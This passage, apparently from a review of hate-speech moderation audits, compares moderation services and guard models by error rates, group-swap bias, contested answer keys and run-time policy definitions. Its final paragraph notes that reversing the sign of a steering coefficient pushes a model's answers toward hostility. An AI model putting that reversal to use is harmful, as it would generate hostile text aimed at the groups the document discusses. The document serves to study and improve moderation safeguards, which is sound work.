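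These comparisons show that systems differ, but not which of them make mistakes. To count mistakes, auditors need to compare each system's verdicts with labels that people have already given the same posts.

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and compared the verdicts with the labels in four datasets. One dataset, HateXplain, is full of slurs and open insults, while the hateful sentences in another, ToxiGen, mostly avoid them. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

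| Service | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI is doubtful because the paper's reported accuracy on the same test implies about 54%. Either way, all five services missed a large share of the hate in ToxiGen. On HateXplain, they missed much less but flagged a lot of harmless text.

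To find out why the services misjudged posts, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in those posts and measured how the scores changed. They also read 928 wrongly flagged posts and 1,086 missed ones. Words such as "gay", "Jews" and "Muslim" raised the scores of harmless posts, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones. Between 19% and 28% of each service's misses were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the targeted group by an indirect or unfamiliar name. The services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was especially likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

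The services wrongly flagged some counter-speech, which is speech that opposes hate. In one such post, the writer complained about white people who use the n-word and pass it off as dark humour. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's wrong flags. Reclaimed language made up 10% of OpenAI's, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's. These are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show that Google handles reclaimed slurs well. Google wrongly flagged so many plain descriptive statements that other kinds of error make up a small part of its total.

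An audit of Twitch, a live-streaming site, tested the reliance on particular words more directly. Twitch offers streamers a tool called AutoMod that blocks messages in their chat. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up streams that no other users would see and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments, but only 6% to 7% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate.

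The researchers then took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod blocked all of them. They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences that used 20 sensitive phrases to educate or empower, which Twitch's guidelines allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. By Twitch's own definition, it was wrong about most hateful comments and most of these harmless sentences.

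Better tools than AutoMod existed at the time. Given Twitch's guidelines, seven openly available language models caught between 72% and 86% of hateful comments in a comparison where AutoMod caught 24%. But newer systems don't necessarily handle reclaimed slurs better. Chance and Chang tested eight systems based on language models, plus Perspective, on the 300 posts with slurs that members of the targeted groups had labelled for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every value for the n-word was negative. As a group, systems built for moderation did no better than general models. WildGuard's developers designed it mainly to judge exchanges with a chatbot rather than social media posts, but a platform could easily use it on posts anyway.

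### Changing only the group

Auditors can look for unequal treatment without deciding which posts are hateful. Hartmann and colleagues replaced a word for a majority group with a word for a minority group in otherwise identical sentences. In harmless sentences, this raised moderation scores most for LGBTQ+ people, and the increase was much larger for the word "gay" (0.24 on average) than for the broader label (0.05). Scores from OpenAI's service changed least.

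The swap is informative only if it leaves the meaning otherwise unchanged, which rules out reclaimed slurs, because no group has an exact equivalent of another group's. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit that ran its models in September 2026, uses HateCheck, a collection of labelled test sentences. It found 421 sentence templates that work for all seven groups in the collection and have the same correct label for each. Another 132 work only for some groups, and 81 of those are about reclaimed slurs.

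Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured unequal treatment with an answer key instead. They ran 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes, through five services. For each of nine identity groups, they calculated

suppression = (share of acceptable texts about the group that the service flags) / (share of all acceptable texts that it flags)

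A value above 1 means the service wrongly flags texts about that group more often than usual. The worst value was 5.05 for OpenAI's service and 2.96 for Claude, both for longer texts about men. Llama Guard's worst value was 2.35, for texts about religions other than Christianity. Perspective did best, and its worst value was 1.58, for comments about LGBT people.

The ratio alone can mislead. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3% of the longer texts overall, so its ratio of 5.05 means it wrongly flagged about 15% of those about men. Claude had a lower ratio but wrongly flagged about 25% of the longer texts about men. Many of these errors had nothing to do with hate speech. When the researchers read 50 wrongly flagged longer texts for each service, violence was the most common subject for four of the five services. The reasons for flagging also differed by group. Services tended to link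 disability with self-harm, LGBT and straight people with sex, and religions other than Christianity with hate.

A developer who uses one such system to filter training data and another to filter outputs may remove text about the same people at both stages. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three output classifiers on sentences from web pages. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively.

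In their most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans. This result needs more caution because 99.3% of those sentences also contained a word from a list of sexual terms, so many may have come from pornographic sites. Unlike a swap, a comparison of real sentences can't separate the effect of mentioning a group from the effect of the subjects people write about alongside it.

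### Whose definition is in the answer key

Marking a system's verdicts right or wrong requires a definition of hate speech, or at least of acceptable text. Proebsting and colleagues treated a film summary as acceptable if the film's American age rating was PG-13 or lower. This is a reasonable way to label thousands of texts without paying annotators, but it holds every service to the American film industry's standard.

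Answer keys also contain labels that the auditors reject. Hartmann and colleagues read the posts that services had supposedly missed and thought 7% to 12% were not hateful. Of the posts that services had supposedly flagged by mistake, they thought 2% to 13% were hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%.

The problem is worse for reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang based their answer key on the question about kinds of reclamation, on which the annotators had barely agreed. Merging two of the three possible answers may have improved agreement, but the majority vote is still an unstable standard. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the targeted group, while systems such as WildGuard saw only the text. The low scores may therefore reflect problems with the answer key as much as errors by the systems. The answer key is less of an excuse for WildGuard, which flagged every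 reclaimed use and nearly everything else.

Auditors often avoid disputed labels by keeping only posts on which annotators agreed. Shukla and colleagues counted a post in one dataset as hateful only if its annotators unanimously found it offensive, and AutoMod still missed 81% of these hateful posts. When they relaxed the threshold, AutoMod missed even more. Keeping only posts on which annotators agreed makes the reference labels more reliable, but it removes the posts that would show whose definition of hate speech a system follows.

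Suppose groups A and B label the same 1,000 posts and agree on 800. A system that always follows A's definition matches 100% of A's labels and 80% of B's. If the auditor drops the 200 disputed posts, the system scores 100% against both groups' labels, and the auditor can't see that it sides with A whenever the groups disagree.

Auditors who compare systems with one another don't need to choose a definition, but they can't tell which system is right. Of the three output classifiers that Stranisci and colleagues tested, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (kappa 0.60), while Llama Guard agreed much less with either (0.34 and 0.30). A majority vote would therefore usually count Llama Guard as wrong. When two annotators read 500 of the sentences, however, they would have kept 91.3% of what the classifiers flagged. The annotators were linguistics students who agreed only moderately with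 each other, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems had disagreed, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, the result shows how far systems can agree with one another while disagreeing with people. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), which compared three automated judges, notes that agreement "cannot determine which labels are correct".

Comparing systems is still a way to find contentious posts with little human labelling. An auditor could run several systems on a million posts and ask people from the affected groups to label only those on which the systems disagree. This would miss any error that all the systems share, such as failing to recognise a coded insult.

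### Testing a model after removal

These audits mostly tested systems that judge text, but auditors can use the same two methods on a model that writes text. To test against an answer key, they send the model a set of prompts and have people or a classifier label its replies as hateful or not. To make a comparison, they send the same prompts to the model before and after the developer's changes, or to two models whose developers both say they have removed hate speech.

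A single hateful reply disproves a claim that the model can no longer produce any. Clean replies prove much less. If an auditor samples n prompts at random and finds no hateful reply, the true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

For 10,000 prompts, the limit is 0.03%, or 300 hateful replies per million. The calculation also assumes that the judge never misses a hateful reply. If it missed 75.4% of them, as Perspective did on ToxiGen, the limit would rise to about 0.12%. Neither limit applies to prompts unlike those in the sample, such as ones an attacker designs to get around the safeguards.

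The result also applies only to the version and interface that the auditor tested. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent the same sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through their websites and APIs. GPT-4o classified 18% of each chatbot's website replies as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API replies and 13% of ChatGPT's. An auditor who tests only the website may therefore overestimate how much moderation a developer will get through the API.

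A before-and-after comparison can show what else a change removed. If the edited model now refuses to discuss a gay wedding, or drops the slurs from its translation of the Arabic caption, the auditor will see the difference. Whether that difference is damage or success depends on the definition of hate speech, which the auditor can't get from the comparison. But the auditor can test the model on posts that groups are known to label differently, as in the example with A and B, to find out which definition its behaviour resembles.

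An auditor who sees only a chatbot's refusal to write a racist joke can't tell whether the developer erased hate speech from the model, trained the model to refuse, or added a separate filter. Shukla and colleagues ran into this problem on Twitch, where some messages disappeared without reaching the chat or AutoMod's list of blocked messages. They suspected that an undocumented filter ran before AutoMod, but could not confirm it from outside.

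An auditor can ask a chatbot that won't write hateful text to sort hateful posts from harmless ones. If it succeeds, it can still recognise hate speech. If it fails, it may have lost the ability or may be refusing to use it. To tell which, the auditor needs access to the model's weights, either to train new probes on its activations or to check whether a little retraining brings the hateful text back.

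Even then, the auditor needs output tests. *Latent Safety Probes* argues that detecting harmful input inside a model does not show that the model behaves safely.

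## Supplying the definition when the model runs

A developer can leave a model's knowledge of hate speech in place and supply a definition each time the model runs, either as a written policy or as a profile of what one user finds offensive. A chatbot that can still recognise hate speech may therefore be working as its developer intended. With the same model, a forum for gay men could allow reclaimed slurs and a school could ban them. This works only if the model applies the definition it receives, even where that definition differs from what it learned in training.

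### Definitions built from parts

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research papers, social networks, official documents and two chatbots into 14 elements. Four elements make up a basic definition: a form of communication, a target, some problematic content, and a link between the attack and a characteristic that the target shares with a group. Without that link, the definition covers any offensive remark about anyone. Another four give details of the basic ones, such as a list of characteristics like race and religion. The remaining six add other information: effects on society, effects on individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to laws.

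The researchers wrote a fixed phrase for each element they tested, so that their definitions differed only in which elements they contained. They asked three fairly small models to classify 3,901 texts from each of three datasets: HateCheck (artificial test sentences), Learning from the Worst (deliberately difficult examples), and Measuring Hate Speech (real social media posts). Each model did this with no definition, with the dataset's own definition, and with 17 definitions built from the elements. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

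| Model | HateCheck: none | HateCheck: with definitions | Learning from the Worst: none | Learning from the Worst: with definitions | Measuring Hate Speech: none | Measuring Hate Speech: with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.8 | 76.0–80.1 | 72.1 | 71.8–74.2 | 75.9 | 69.1–74.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 73.9–81.7 | 56.1 | 53.0–62.2 | 79.1 | 75.6–78.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 74.4–76.3 | 61.0 | 62.3–64.2 | 74.2 | 74.3–75.5 |

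The choice of definition changed Mistral's score by up to nine points and Flan-T5's by less than two. On two datasets, Llama-3 did best without a definition, though Melis and colleagues suspect that its training data included HateCheck.

Single elements of a definition sometimes had the desired effect. With no definition, Mistral misjudged 35% of HateCheck's misleading harmless sentences, such as insults aimed at one person, and 19% of its less direct hateful ones. A definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality or opinions lowered the first error rate to 23% but raised the second to 27%. One that mentioned implicit hate lowered both, to 28% and 16%.

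Reclaimed slurs were a harder test. The basic definition requires "malevolent intentions", which people reclaiming a slur don't have, so a model that followed the definition should not have flagged these sentences. Averaged over all conditions, Llama-3 wrongly flagged 71% of them, Flan-T5 48% and Mistral 5%. The models received the same definitions, so most of this difference must come from the models. Mistral also missed 39% of the hateful sentences with slurs, compared with 5% for Llama-3, so its low figure doesn't show that it could tell reclaimed slurs from hateful ones.

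### Following the text or falling back on training

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested more directly whether a supplied definition overrides a model's own. Nine models judged 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, first with only the name of the category, such as "toxic", and then with definitions or examples. The dataset's definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across the prompts, the models corrected 34.8% of the mistakes they had made with only the name. They corrected about half of the mistakes they had made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

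The researchers also supplied definitions from the wrong datasets. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, made the models flag too few texts by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad ones, which covered any disruptive behaviour, made them flag too many by 9 to 13 points. The models therefore did respond to the wording of the definitions. However, their average AUROC, which depends only on how they rank texts, was 0.868 without a definition, 0.864 with the right one and 0.849 with wrong ones. This suggests that a definition mainly moves a model's threshold, which can't settle a dispute over reclaimed slurs, and does less to change how the model ranks texts.

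These figures probably overstate how much the models disregard the definitions they are given. Casanova and colleagues counted an answer as wrong when it differed from the dataset's label, and annotators don't always apply the definition that their dataset states. One definition from the wrong dataset even produced slightly higher accuracy than the right ones (82.6%). Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

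A model's confidence can't be used to detect a mismatch, because it averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong. Casanova and colleagues suggest a quick check before deployment, which is to ask the model to explain the concept in its own words and measure how similar the explanation is to the intended definition. After they adjusted for differences between datasets, this similarity had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy. The correlation is strong enough to help choose between models, but too weak for the check to replace a test on labelled posts.

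### Guard models that read a policy

Developers have also trained guard models, which judge text instead of chatting, to read a policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes whose weights anyone can download. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator puts the policy in the system message, the instructions a model receives first. The model then reads the text, writes out its reasoning and ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

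*AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces a newer guard model, treats a policy as a list of labelled rules:

p = [(ℓ₁, r₁), …, (ℓ_M, r_M)]

Each r is a rule in ordinary language, and each ℓ is the label for that rule. A label has no meaning outside the policy, so H1 could stand for hate speech on one forum and cheating at games on another. A policy for the Arabic Instagram post might define attacks on gay people under H1 and add under H2 that people may quote or reclaim slurs used against them. The operator would also have to tell the model who wrote the post, because H2 is of little use otherwise. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a tool report when such context is missing instead of scoring the text anyway.

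Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are less flexible. Hartmann and colleagues describe both as taking their definition from a policy prompt, while *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) classes them as models with a fixed list of risks. Both descriptions can be true, because an operator can edit the prompt but can't change the categories the model learned in training. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025 (NVIDIA, *llama guard 4 12b*, 2025), learned a list of hazards based on one from the industry group MLCommons. The previous version answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories violated (Microsoft, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*). If an operator rewrote the hate category to allow reclaimed slurs, the model might still apply the original definition.

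### Tests of policy-following

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and had to judge each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%, and the models from which OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32%. The extra training therefore helped, but both gpt-oss-safeguard models still made at least one error on more than half the texts.

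SafePyramid is a harder public test, with 1,000 conversations in ten areas that include discrimination and content moderation. For each conversation, a model must identify exactly which rules of a policy the chatbot or user broke. At the first level, the policy has about 16 independent rules. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, which bring the total to about 29. The third has about 33 rules and uses invented concepts so that a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table gives the share of conversations for which a model identified exactly the right set of rules.

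| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the ten general models tested. The scores understate how accurately models judge individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. If a model judged each rule independently with accuracy a, it would get all 16 right with probability a¹⁶, so GPT-5.5's 54.0% corresponds to an accuracy of about 96% per rule. A forum with one short policy on hate speech needs a model to do much less than SafePyramid tests. Other language models wrote the policies and labels. Experts agreed with over 90% of the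 labels they checked, so some of the counted errors are probably labeling mistakes.

The invented concepts test most directly whether models follow the text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time, exceptions and conditions did not lower its score, but the invented concepts cut it from 51.5% to 12.1%. Unfamiliar terms make a policy harder for anyone to read, so the model's built-in ideas can't explain the whole drop. Still, an operator with an unusual definition of hate speech should expect more mistakes than one whose definition resembles common usage. Even with familiar rules, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own opinion, a mistake that would lead a moderation system to remove counter-speech.

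The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard scored 71.8% on another test, DynaBench, in which a model judges only whether a conversation broke a policy. But Zhang and colleagues point out that many DynaBench rules resemble "Never use emojis", so a good score is weak evidence that a model can identify hate speech.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, with smaller classifiers choosing which content that model examines. A platform that does the same applies its written policy only to the posts the smaller classifiers select, so a coded insult they miss will stay up even if the policy prohibits it.

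### Adjusting the output for one user

A definition can also come from a single user. *STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adjusted a model's output to individual users without retraining the model. Trache used Perspective to score chatbots' answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated those answers, for six attributes, such as insult and threat. For each user, he averaged the scores for each attribute, giving more weight to answers the user had disliked. He then assigned the user to the attribute on which their average ranked highest compared with other users' averages.

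Llama-3.1-8B then processed each prompt under three sets of instructions: the normal ones, some that asked for careful and respectful language, and some that asked for hostile language of the kind that the user seemed to dislike. Before each word, a model gives every possible next word a score z. Trache combined the three scores:

z_new = z_normal + α(z_careful − z_hostile)

Suppose an insult scores 2 under the normal instructions, 0 under the careful ones and 3 under the hostile ones, while a polite word scores 1, 2 and 0. If these are the only two words available, the model normally picks the insult 73% of the time. With α = 1, the insult's score falls to −1 and the polite word's rises to 3, so the model picks the insult only about 2% of the time.

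Trache measured success by comparing the Perspective scores of each new answer with those of an answer the user had accepted. The average difference shrank by 12.65% at the strongest setting, α = 2.2, but grew by 8.65% with weak steering, at α = 0.25. At the strongest setting, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 70.6% to 70.2%.

The thesis doesn't show that users preferred the new answers, because nobody asked them. It also doesn't compare a user's own attribute with a randomly chosen one, so the improvement may come from making answers more polite for everyone. The profiles are also doubtful, because the calculation never compares disliked answers with liked ones. A user who saw many threatening answers and rated every answer the same would still look sensitive to threats.

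One user asked whether brown people who are not African American can say the n-word. The normal answer was a short "no", while the steered answer was longer and discussed history and cultural sensitivity. The steered answer counted as a failure because its Perspective scores were further from the accepted answer's, although Trache notes that it wasn't necessarily worse.

### Judging as a member of a group

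A developer who has no ratings from a user might describe the user's group instead. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) asked eight models to judge whether posts were offensive from the viewpoint of eight personas, such as "Black woman" or "white man". They compared the answers with labels from annotators of each persona's race and gender.

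Asking a model to imagine being the persona gave significantly better results than an ordinary prompt in 34 of the 64 model-persona combinations, and worse results in seven. It helped seven of the eight models predict white men's labels, but it helped only one predict Hispanic women's labels and made two worse at it. Hispanic women called 65% of the posts they labelled offensive, the highest share of any group, while the persona prompts made models call fewer posts offensive. The prompt defined an offensive post as one that could offend *anyone*, not only members of the persona's group, which may have added to the confusion.

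More elaborate prompts helped in more cases. One included a description of the group's values that a language model had written from 14 labelled examples. It beat the ordinary prompt in 42 combinations, but did worse for Hispanic women with six of the eight models. The best method combined the yes-or-no answers from four prompts. A small classifier, trained on some of each group's labels, learned which verdict to give for each pattern of answers. It beat the ordinary prompt in 58 combinations and never did worse. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible patterns, so this classifier is little more than a table of corrections. But someone has to collect the labels to train it, which makes the method less convenient than supplying a definition in words.

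### Who controls the definition

A written policy is much easier to revise than a model. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that operators can change the rules in hours instead of weeks. If a new slur appears, or a community reclaims an old one, the operator can edit a sentence of the policy. The operator can also use different policies in different countries, perhaps based on each country's criminal law. If the policy is published, users can cite it when they appeal, which they couldn't do with a direction in a model's activations.

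The same flexibility gives a lot of power to whoever writes the policy. A guard model could enforce a government's ban on criticising the state religion just as it would enforce any other definition. Hartmann and colleagues want the developers of any successor to Perspective to define toxicity together with the communities it affects and to record where those communities disagree. The nonprofit ROOST plans to offer shared policy templates, which would save small platforms a lot of work. But if most platforms adopted the same template unchanged, the people who wrote it would have much the same influence that Jigsaw had.

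Outsiders cannot inspect a policy that its author keeps private or changes without notice. Hartmann and colleagues observe that developers record versions of prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw recorded versions of Perspective. Two researchers could both report results from gpt-oss-safeguard but have measured different things because one had added a sentence about slurs to the policy. This is easier to fix than most problems with run-time definitions. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used tool for testing language models, gives each test a version number. When contributors change a test in a way that affects results, they raise the number and describe the change. Policy authors could do the same and publish the policy's text with every result.

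Even a published policy doesn't fully explain a decision, because what the model learned about hate speech in training also affects the result. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, but OpenAI cautions that this reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy. An operator therefore needs to test the policy and the model together on posts whose correct labels under the policy are known.

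Finally, a definition supplied at run time leaves the model able to write hate speech. Trache's method depends on this ability because it uses the model's predictions of what a hostile writer would say next. Anyone who can run the model this way can also reverse the sign of α, which makes the same calculation push every answer toward hostility. A company can prevent this by keeping the model on its own servers, but not once it publishes the weights.
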